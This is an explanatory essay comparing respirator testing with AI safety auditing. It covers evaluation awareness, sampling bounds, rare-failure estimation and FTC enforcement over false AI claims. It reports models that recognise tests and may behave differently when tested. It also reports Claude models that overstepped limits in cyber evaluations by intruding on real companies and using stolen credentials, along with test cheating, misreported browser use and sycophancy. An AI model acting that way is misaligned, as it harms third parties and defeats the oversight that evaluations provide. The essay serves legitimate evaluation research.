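Attestation proves that two models are the same, but it doesn't show whether either is safe. It also covers only what the chip measured. If the filters and instructions run on a different server, the company can weaken them without changing the model's hash. If the hash includes them, every small repair changes it, and the auditor has to decide whether the new version needs a new test. Companies update their products so often that she might have to make that decision every week.

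The company could also attack its own hardware. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. Someone with those keys can sign a false hash. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a company has if it owns the data centre. Chip manufacturers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks by the server's owner. An auditor who distrusts the developer would therefore want the servers in someone else's building, or at least seals and surprise inspections.

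## Choosing a test that predicts behaviour in use

NIOSH's test measured how well a mask's material stopped particles, but a wearer also needs the mask to seal against the face. Suppose a mask's filter stops 99% of particles, but a tenth of the wearer's air leaks in beside the nose. Of every 1,000 particles in the air, 100 come in through the gap and 9 get through the filter, so the wearer breathes in 109. A mask with a 95% filter that leaks only 2% of the air lets in 69. A filter test would rank the first mask higher, although the second protects better.

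Leaks were a concern with the imported masks. According to Andrews and colleagues, about 90% of those NIOSH tested up to 6 May 2020 had ear loops, as did 95% of those it tested later. NIOSH warned on its results page that ear loops made a proper fit difficult and that users had to ensure it themselves.

Testing the material alone still made sense. A filter works the same way whoever wears it, so one laboratory result was useful to every hospital that had the mask. Fit depends on the wearer's face, and American employers normally have to check it for each worker. The filter test could rule a mask out, because a mask that filters 10% of particles gives poor protection even if it fits well.

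### Hard questions and ordinary use

AI developers often test a model on requests they expect to cause trouble. This is a good way to find out whether the model can fail, but it gives a poor estimate of how often it will fail in ordinary use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) measured this gap at OpenAI. The company's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", which are real user requests that made earlier models misbehave. The paper examined whether those results predicted which kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common in ChatGPT after a new model came out. Among the kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the results predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This figure is imprecise because it rests on at most 27 cases, but a test that predicted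 well should have done much better.

An auditor therefore has to choose a test that suits the claim. If a developer says criminals can't get help with a weapon, she needs hard requests and persistent testers. If a toy maker says its bear is safe for a four-year-old, she will learn more from long, ordinary conversations like PIRG's.

### Why the filter test was dependable

Within its limits, the filter test was very dependable. NIOSH's procedure was public and repeatable, and the physics was well understood. Filter fibres catch large particles because these can't follow the air as it bends around a fibre, and very small ones because their random motion carries them into the fibres. Particles in between are the hardest to stop. NIOSH tested with particles close to that size, so a mask that stopped 95% of them would generally do at least as well against others. A mask also can't behave differently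 because it is being tested. Material that filters 96% in the machine will filter about 96% on a hospital ward, as long as the air goes through it.

AI evaluators have no such physics to rely on, and nobody has found a type of request that is hardest for every model to handle safely. A model that handles one set of requests safely may therefore still fail on a set that looks easier. For example, it might refuse 500 carefully written requests for a weapon and then comply with a clumsy one that nobody thought to test. Evaluators also lack an agreed method, and many models can recognise when they are being tested.

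### One model, several scores

Two competent evaluators can get different results from the same model. One may let it browse the web, run code or make more attempts at each request. One evaluator's questions may also have been in the model's training data.

The wording of a question can greatly change a test's result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed models transcripts of AI conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On the same transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 answered "test" no more than 5% of the time when asked about the motive for the conversation, but more than 89% of the time when asked about its origin. Both answers are defensible, because these benchmarks consist of practical work such as fixing software, but an evaluator who asked only one of the questions would have published a misleading number.

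Evaluators also disagree about what to count. When Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering a question, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks in an evaluation by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which included the substitute answers in Fable 5's score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

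The blended score fairly describes what a customer gets. Neither approach shows what Fable 5 could do on the blocked questions with its safeguards off, which is what an auditor worried about misuse would most want to know.

A standard procedure would remove much of this disagreement. But even if every evaluator got the same score, it could still be a poor predictor of the model's behaviour in real use if the model behaved differently in tests.

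### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model transcripts and ask which ones are tests. In 2025 Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the answers using AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. Li and colleagues report that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work.

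Li and colleagues ran a similar study in 2026 with 746 transcripts, many of them newer, and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family. Size also seems to matter, since *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

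The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the choice of transcripts affects the result. Li and colleagues found that models of every family tended to judge conversations with Claude models as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models. A researcher could therefore change the ranking of models by changing the mix of transcripts.

A model that can spot a test when someone asks may not think about tests otherwise. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for unprompted signs of awareness:

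| What GPT-5.2 did | In tests | In real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Called the conversation a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoned that it was in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoned about how others were overseeing it | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

The test figures in the last two rows come only from alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming or cheating. The clues that gave the tests away were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

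Models probably recognise many tests without saying so in their written reasoning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of six open-weight models. In every model they found a pattern that separated test questions from real conversations better than chance. But when they gave the models 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested. The strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The pattern may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and casual chat, so it is weaker evidence of awareness than a model's plain statement that it is being tested.

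The newest figures from a developer are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. On cheema's (2026) reading in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's system card reports a high awareness score for 43% of the transcripts from the company's automated behaviour audits. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. A high score means the model's internal state indicates that treating the situation as a test affected a concrete choice.

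The criticism in Cheema's title is good. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the audits made Mythos 5.2 look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot control, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If that pattern holds generally, simulated tests will underestimate how often robots act dangerously in use. But the researchers did not control which episodes aroused suspicion, and those episodes may have differed from the others in other ways. In one episode where the model suspected a test, it reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, then decided that it was probably expected to go ahead, and did so.

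Some evaluators already treat a model's awareness of being tested as a reason to withhold a verdict. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. More generally, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, that many of the properties people rely on to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

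### The comparison with Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where the Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The company admitted the cheating in 2015. Repeating the laboratory test more carefully would not have revealed it, because the cars passed that test.

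An AI model that behaves well only in tests would fool an auditor in much the same way. But people at Volkswagen wrote the software to cheat, so investigators could look for the code and whoever had ordered it. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In the Olmo models, whose developer publishes versions from each stage of training, Heidari and colleagues found that the internal pattern was present before the developer had trained the models to hold conversations. Finding such a pattern would therefore not show that the developer had cheated.

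Volkswagen's software also always made the car cleaner during the test, whereas an AI model that recognises a test may behave better, worse or no differently. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may notice a test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. A model that did so reliably could still be tested accurately, however good it was at spotting tests. Auditors should therefore measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it notices a test, as Cheema recommends, as well as how often it notices.

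The road test is harder to copy for AI. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and drive it with measuring equipment on board, but an AI system is used in millions of private conversations on the developer's computers.

### When the test does the damage

NIOSH could test ten masks without endangering anyone. Tests of AI hacking skills harmed outsiders several times in 2026.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a mock computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access. That was wrong, because the testing environments, which an outside firm had built, were misconfigured. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three of the models did:

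- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

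Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. In September it revised that view, concluding that the models had been reckless and had explained away good evidence that the internet was real. When investigators replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

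Tests of hacking skill accidentally revealed misalignment more severe than any that Anthropic's behavioural audits had found before release.

Government testers have had similar trouble. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute also describes another case, in which a model ran code on an outside service while trying to cheat in a misconfigured exercise. The institute's security system raised an alert, and the model did no damage.

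These tests are dangerous partly because testers switch off safeguards to measure a model's full abilities accurately, and a realistic exercise may need something that looks like the internet. Sealing the model off makes the test safer but may make it easier for the model to recognise as a test. An outside auditor should at least confirm for herself that the environment is isolated, and have someone watching who can stop the run. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before testing its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

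Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents on a simulated internet. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, this time correctly. The newer models do look safer, but these runs don't show how often any of the three would do the same to a real company.

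### More realistic tests, and secret ones

The obvious remedy is to make tests look more like real use, and some evidence suggests that this changes the results. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of agents built on Google's Gemini models in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. Artificial scenarios may have inflated the earlier rates, but the reduction in nudges could also explain part of the drop.

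Developers can check their own tests for realism. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with real traffic by how often the Beam model generated claims that it was being tested. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, where its output sometimes identified what the user was trying to do. This check is useful and takes few resources, but it can't detect awareness that doesn't appear in the model's output.

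Some tests will look suspicious to a model however well the testers build them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment from awareness that comes from the task itself. Many of the risks UK AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes jobs that AI models probably don't do yet. If a model is suddenly put in charge of such a job, the most reasonable explanation is that it is being tested.

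A private test set protects against inflated scores, because a model can't have memorised answers that were never published. But a model can still recognise a test without having seen the questions. Williams and colleagues included two private OpenAI evaluations, and GPT-5.2 identified them as tests about as reliably as it did the public ones.

### Looking inside the model

If researchers could read a model's internal state reliably, they would not have to depend on its output. They can already alter that state with a technique called steering, in which they add a chosen pattern to the model's activations while it is writing and see what changes. Heidari and colleagues used steering to make models mention tests more often, which suggests that the pattern they found affects what models write and is not just a by-product.

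An auditor would want to steer the other way, suppressing awareness and then checking whether the model behaves worse. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's own, in which changing awareness-related patterns changed safety-relevant behaviour. These studies are the best evidence that awareness can distort a safety test, but the method is still rough. When Heidari and colleagues steered too strongly, one model returned empty answers. A change in behaviour is hard to interpret if the steering has also damaged the model.

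Evidence from a model's internals has so far been only modestly helpful in real investigations. Even with complete access to Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded only that its analyses of the model's internals "weakly" suggested a mismatch between what the model said and its internal state. Outsiders can do this kind of work on open-weight models, but they need the developer's permission for any other model.

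### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed the method that comes closest to testing a model in use. They take real ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. A new model then writes the next reply. The researchers count how often it misbehaves, use that rate to forecast the rate after release, and later compare the forecast with the actual rate.

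These simulated conversations contain few of the clues that distinguish ordinary tests from real use. GPT-5.2's rates of evaluation awareness in them were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real use on all three measures in the table above.

The forecasts predicted the direction of change well. On the same cases, the simulated conversations were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts. The forecasts were less accurate about the size of the rates. For GPT-5.4, only 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour had forecasts that were more accurate than assuming no change.

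The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the simulation and the live product, and they think engineers can fix these.

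Old conversations are also a weak guide to new uses. If a new model can do jobs that its predecessor could not, nobody will have asked for them yet. The main study left out business customers, the API and OpenAI's coding agent, although the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another model imitate the responses of the software tools that an agent uses. A GPT-5.4 judge did no better than chance at telling the real sessions from the simulated ones. That is promising, but it shows only that the sessions looked real to one model, and forecasts based on them could still be inaccurate.

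Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can try the method on public ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. About 64% of the time, forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more. That is a weak test, but an auditor could run it with only ordinary API access to the model.

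She could not check the forecast against what happened after release, because only the developer can see the real conversations. Outsiders know about OpenAI's miss on calculator hacking because OpenAI chose to publish it.

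## How much a sample shows, and when to test again

When all ten masks a hospital sent to NIOSH passed, the hospital still had to decide whether to use the masks it had kept. Ten passes are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a fifth of the masks in a large lot are bad and the hospital draws ten at random. Each mask has an 80% chance of being good, so the chance that all ten pass is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

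The hospital can also ask how bad a lot could be and still have a 5% chance of passing. If p is the share of bad masks, it needs the p for which (1 − p)^10 = 0.05. The answer is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. It is a limit on how bad the lot plausibly is, not an estimate of how bad it is. The bound falls slowly as the sample grows:

| Masks drawn at random, all good | Share of the lot that could still be bad |
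|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

### One failure against ten passes

A single mask that filters only 1.1% of particles refutes the claim that every mask in the lot filters at least 95%, but proving that claim would require testing the whole lot.

The claim is this easy to refute only because it allows no exceptions. If a seller promised that 99% of its masks would filter at least 95% of particles, a sample of ten from a lot that exactly met the promise would still contain at least one bad mask about 10% of the time. A buyer who found one would have reason to suspect that the promise was false but couldn't prove it from that sample.

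Random sampling matters much more for confirming a claim than for refuting it. A bad mask counts against a claim about every unit even if the sender went looking for it. A pass is evidence about the rest of the lot only if the bad masks had a fair chance of being in the sample. If a seller picks out ten good masks, the 26% bound does not apply.

An honest sender can also make the calculation wrong by choosing masks that resemble each other. The sender of the NAFY masks, for example, may have taken two from each packet. If masks from the same packet are always alike, ten masks from five packets give only five independent results, and the upper bound rises from 26% to 45%.

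### The next lot may be different

The bound applies only to the lot that the masks came from. NIOSH tested 25 lots of masks labelled Makrite 9500-N95, with lot numbers that look like dates in 2020. Here are five of them:

| Lot number | Worst unit | Best unit |
|---|---|---|
| 060520 | 95.27% | 99.27% |
| 060620 | 30.20% | 53.00% |
| 060720 | 90.71% | 98.37% |
| 060820 | 97.75% | 99.63% |
| 062820 | 99.45% | 99.92% |

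If the numbers are production dates, a buyer who tested masks made on 5 June and then accepted masks made the next day would have received ones that let through about half the particles or more. The first three lots all carried the same factory's name, although NIOSH could not verify who made any of them.

NIOSH tested lot 061520 twice. In one test every mask filtered more than 96% of particles, and in the other the worst mask filtered 94%, so whether the lot passed depended on which masks NIOSH tested.

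Results for the same model could also change over time. Aoxing's AX-KF95 filtered between 99.02% and 99.57% of particles in a 2020 report, but between 78.87% and 89.75% in a 2021 report. Whatever the cause, the 2020 result would have misled a buyer who relied on it in 2021.

### Identical copies, different answers

AI models don't have this problem, because every exact copy of a model has the same weights. A test of one copy covers all of them, as long as the provider has not substituted another model without saying so. The model's answers still vary with the request and by chance.

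*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how much chance affects whether a model refuses a request. For each request, the researchers compared a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority of 20 answers. The two agreed 92.5% of the time, so a test that sent each request once would misclassify about one in 13. With three answers per request, agreement rose to 95%.

Answering dangerous requests safely most of the time is not enough, because one harmful answer may be all a criminal needs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to small open-weight models without any jailbreak. They first took one answer to each question with the randomness switched off, then 10,000 with it on.

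| Model | Harmful answer on the single try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% of questions | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged the answers, and its mistakes could account for some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the questions even if the tested model were perfectly safe. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests the judge was more accurate than that, so most of the increase for the two worst models is probably real.

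Small changes in wording can also change the result. Angell and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer about once in 5,000 tries when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When they asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 45%. An auditor who tested only the first wording would have passed a model that answers harmfully almost half the time on the second.

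### Three divided by the number of trials

An auditor who sees no failures can calculate an upper bound on an AI model's failure rate as she would for masks. For large samples, she can use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The rule works because the probability of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^n for a failure rate of p, falls to 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n.

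After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If the model handled 10 million similar requests a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million trials without a failure, and even then the model could fail ten times a day.

Safety tests are usually much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives figures for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails once in 100 requests would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time. That rises to 59% for a model that fails once in 1,000 requests and 95% for one that fails once in 10,000. Kaur concludes that such tests are good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones, which seems right.

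One failure can also be weaker evidence than it looks. It would refute a claim that a model never fails, but suppose the auditor wants to know whether the model fails on 1% of requests or on 0.5%. In 520 requests, she should expect about five failures at the higher rate and two or three at the lower, so seeing exactly one favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven.

These calculations assume that the requests are independent, but test writers often produce many variations on a few templates, which creates the same problem as the packets in the NAFY case. Kaur gives a standard correction that divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations on each template and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. With 25 variations and a modest correlation of 0.1, 520 requests give about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound after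 a clean run rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

Developers seldom publish enough detail for anyone to make the correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but Kaur points out that the company sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many were harmful. The failure rate per response, which matters more to users, can't be calculated from the card.

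Much larger tests can also miss rare failures. OpenAI tested a method that replays real conversations with a new model, drawing on about 1.3 million conversations. The method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). At 10 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen about 50 times a day.

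### Attackers choose their requests

The sums above all assume that nobody is searching for failures. This is true of masks, because airborne particles reach weak and strong masks alike, but attackers search for requests that make a model fail. A failure rate is an average over requests, so it can understate the risk from an attacker, who needs only the worst one.

Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 100 million of the requests users send. An auditor who tested 3 million requests chosen at random from those users send would have a 97% chance of missing the failure. But an attacker who found it could use it every day and post it online, and it would then no longer be rare.

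Attackers also learn from each refusal. A tester who imitates them may make 100 attempts, each based on the last, but Kaur argues that these count as only one trial. For a second trial, someone else would have to start from scratch.

One such trial can still provide strong evidence if the tester is good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's invented example, a team breaks through 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is acceptably safe. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list of requests would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate was 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the team also broke through acceptably safe models 85% of the time, its failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

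Measuring how good testers are requires giving them a model known to be unsafe and seeing how often they find the problem. Kaur writes that companies often build such models but almost never report the success rate. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether a company's experts found nothing because the model is safe or because they aren't good enough at testing.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

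Researchers who have a model's weights can estimate a rare failure rate without waiting for millions of answers. Angell and colleagues use a technique called importance sampling:

1. They steer the model's internal activations to make a version that gives harmful answers much more often.
2. They collect answers from this unsafe version and pick out the harmful ones.
3. For each harmful answer, they calculate how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version.
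4. They add up these ratios and divide by the total number of answers, including the safe ones.

For example, suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those harmful answers. The original model's failure rate is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about that size from 500 answers. Their estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 answers, though 10,000 answers are too few to check estimates of much rarer failures.

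The method could greatly reduce the cost of an audit, but it needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through an API. If the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original, the sample can also miss some of the original's failures.

Testing a sample of requests estimates the risk for one request at a time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a small test to the riskiest in a much larger set. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers do not adapt, so they are more useful for ordinary growth in use than for a determined attack.

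### What should trigger a new test

A mask buyer needs a new test for each new lot. Similarly, an AI system needs a new test after any change that could alter its answers, such as a new model version, different standing instructions, a new tool or further training.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how quickly a product can change. After OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

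OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard tests of an update had looked good and that the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Repeating earlier tests would therefore not have caught the problem. After an update, an auditor should also let people use the system freely and look for changes that nobody thought to measure.

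She also has to know that an update has happened. OpenAI did not announce this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. An outside auditor could ask developers to publish a dated log of every change.

New instructions can change a system's behaviour without any change to the model. OpenAI first addressed the sycophancy by editing ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had largely dealt with some child-safety weaknesses by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai app. A business that uses the same model through the API with its own instructions may not get that protection, and a later edit to the prompt could remove it from the app.

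A new tool changes the possible consequences of a model's failure. A model that could only suggest deleting a file can delete it once it has access to the computer. People also ask a model for different things when it has new tools.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, changes a model's weights, and its effect on rare failures is hard to measure. Kaur calculates that even for fairly common failures, an auditor needs about 3,700 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520, the auditor would detect it only 23% of the time. Finding "no significant difference" in a small retest is therefore weak evidence that an update was harmless.

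Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give an example with much rarer failures. They fine-tuned a model to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Neither the old version nor the new one typically failed even once in 2,000 runs, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. Measuring the failure rates by direct counting took a few hundred thousand runs.

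Their more efficient method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities and exaggerates the reversal until failures become common. They measure the failure rate at that point and extrapolate back to the actual model before and after fine-tuning. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate failure rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts. But the method needs the word probabilities from both versions, so an auditor of a closed model would need the developer's help.

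Testing everything after every small edit would be too expensive. A reasonable compromise would be a short, fixed test after each change to the instructions and a full test after a change to the weights or tools. Serious incidents should also trigger a new test, even if the system has not changed, because they reveal failures that the old test missed. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents and turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that models with better scores on these tests also behaved more safely in use. Once a developer has used such tests to improve a model, though, an auditor needs new ones, because a good score may only mean that the developer has fixed those particular failures.

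## What happens to an AI claim that fails

A failed test protects people only if someone acts on it. With the masks, regulators and prosecutors used four remedies, and each has an equivalent for AI:

| Remedy | With masks | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the claim | Importers stopped calling the masks respirators | The developer drops a false figure and tells its customers |
| Restrict the use | Hospital staff could use removed respirators only as face masks | The provider blocks some tasks, or serves only users it has checked |
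| Withdraw the product | Border staff detained shipments | The provider switches the model off |
| Penalise the seller | Prosecutors brought charges | A regulator fines the developer |

Relabelling a mask changed both what the seller promised and how people used it, but an AI developer can correct a false claim without anyone using the system differently.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has brought many of the cases over false AI claims. It mostly uses the first remedy.

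### A detector that missed almost half

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), testing showed that the model behind the tool correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's users were submitting marketing copy.

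The 53% figure is less clear than a NIOSH measurement. The analysis applies it to AI-generated text, so it would be the share of machine writing that the tool caught. In that case, it doesn't show how often the tool mistook human writing for AI writing, which is the mistake a student would fear most. The FTC called it the accuracy rate on "general-purpose content" when it announced the case, and that could include human writing too. If it does, the tool did barely better than chance on an even mix of human and machine text. Either way, the figure is far enough from 98% that the ambiguity hardly mattered to the case, but it would matter to a customer deciding whether the tool was still useful.

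The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, sets these terms, among others:

- Workado may make a claim about a detector's effectiveness only if it has reliable evidence for it each time it makes the claim.
- It must keep its test data, with records of why the data suited the product's expected uses and how it kept test data separate from training data.
- It must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, including complaints.
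- It must email subscribers about the settlement.
- FTC staff may pose as customers to check that it complies.

The order lasts 20 years and includes no fine, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the charges. The record-keeping terms are well designed because they would let an investigator spot two common ways to inflate an AI score: testing on the wrong kind of material and testing on examples the model has already seen.

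Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing as well. The FTC declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence were enough. Workado can therefore choose who runs its next test, as mask manufacturers could in April 2020. Unlike the mask regulators at that point, the FTC can demand the records behind a test and buy a subscription under another name to try the detector itself.

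The FTC's analysis of the proposed order also described a requirement to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. That would have let customers judge the evidence, but the final order does not include it.

The email to subscribers is the closest thing in the case to a new label. Workado had to tell them that it had claimed 98% accuracy, that the FTC said it lacked proof, and that it had stopped making the claim. The email then suggests a lesser use for the tool, as "a guide to further improve your writing". But it leaves out the 53% accuracy figure, so subscribers don't learn how bad the tool was. NIOSH published its readings within days, while Workado had up to 180 days after the order to send its emails. Subscribers might not have heard until February 2026 about a case the FTC announced in April 2025.

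### Evidence before the claim

The FTC did not strictly need the 53% figure, because its policy requires anyone who makes an objective claim in an advertisement to have a reasonable basis for it beforehand (FTC, 1984). The reasoning is that an objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it, and buyers would rely on it less if they knew there were none. A seller without a reasonable basis has broken the law even if the claim turns out to be true. Evidence gathered afterwards may persuade the FTC to drop a case or write a narrower order, but it doesn't excuse the seller.

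How much evidence a seller needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If an advertisement cites particular support, such as "tests prove", the seller must have at least the support it cites.

This makes a regulator's job much easier than NIOSH's was. Someone had to test a mask in a machine to show that it filtered 10%, whereas the FTC can ask to see the seller's file. The advantage is greatest where outsiders can't run a good test themselves, as with many AI systems. Suppose a developer advertises that its model refuses more than 99% of requests for help with weapons, and the developer's file contains a test of 50 independent requests, all refused. The true failure rate could still be almost 6%, so the FTC can show that the file doesn't support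 the claim without getting a harmful answer from the model. The developer would need a test of about 300 requests, all refused, to support it.

DoNotPay, which sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and hired no lawyers to check its legal work, according to the FTC's complaint. The FTC also alleged, as it explained in letters to commenters on the case, that the company had falsely promised to find legal violations on a small business's website using only the customer's email address. In January 2025, the FTC (2025) approved a final order requiring the company to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

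The charge about missing evidence did not settle how good the robot lawyer was. A regulator can stop a claim quickly this way, but customers who already rely on the product still don't know whether to keep using it.

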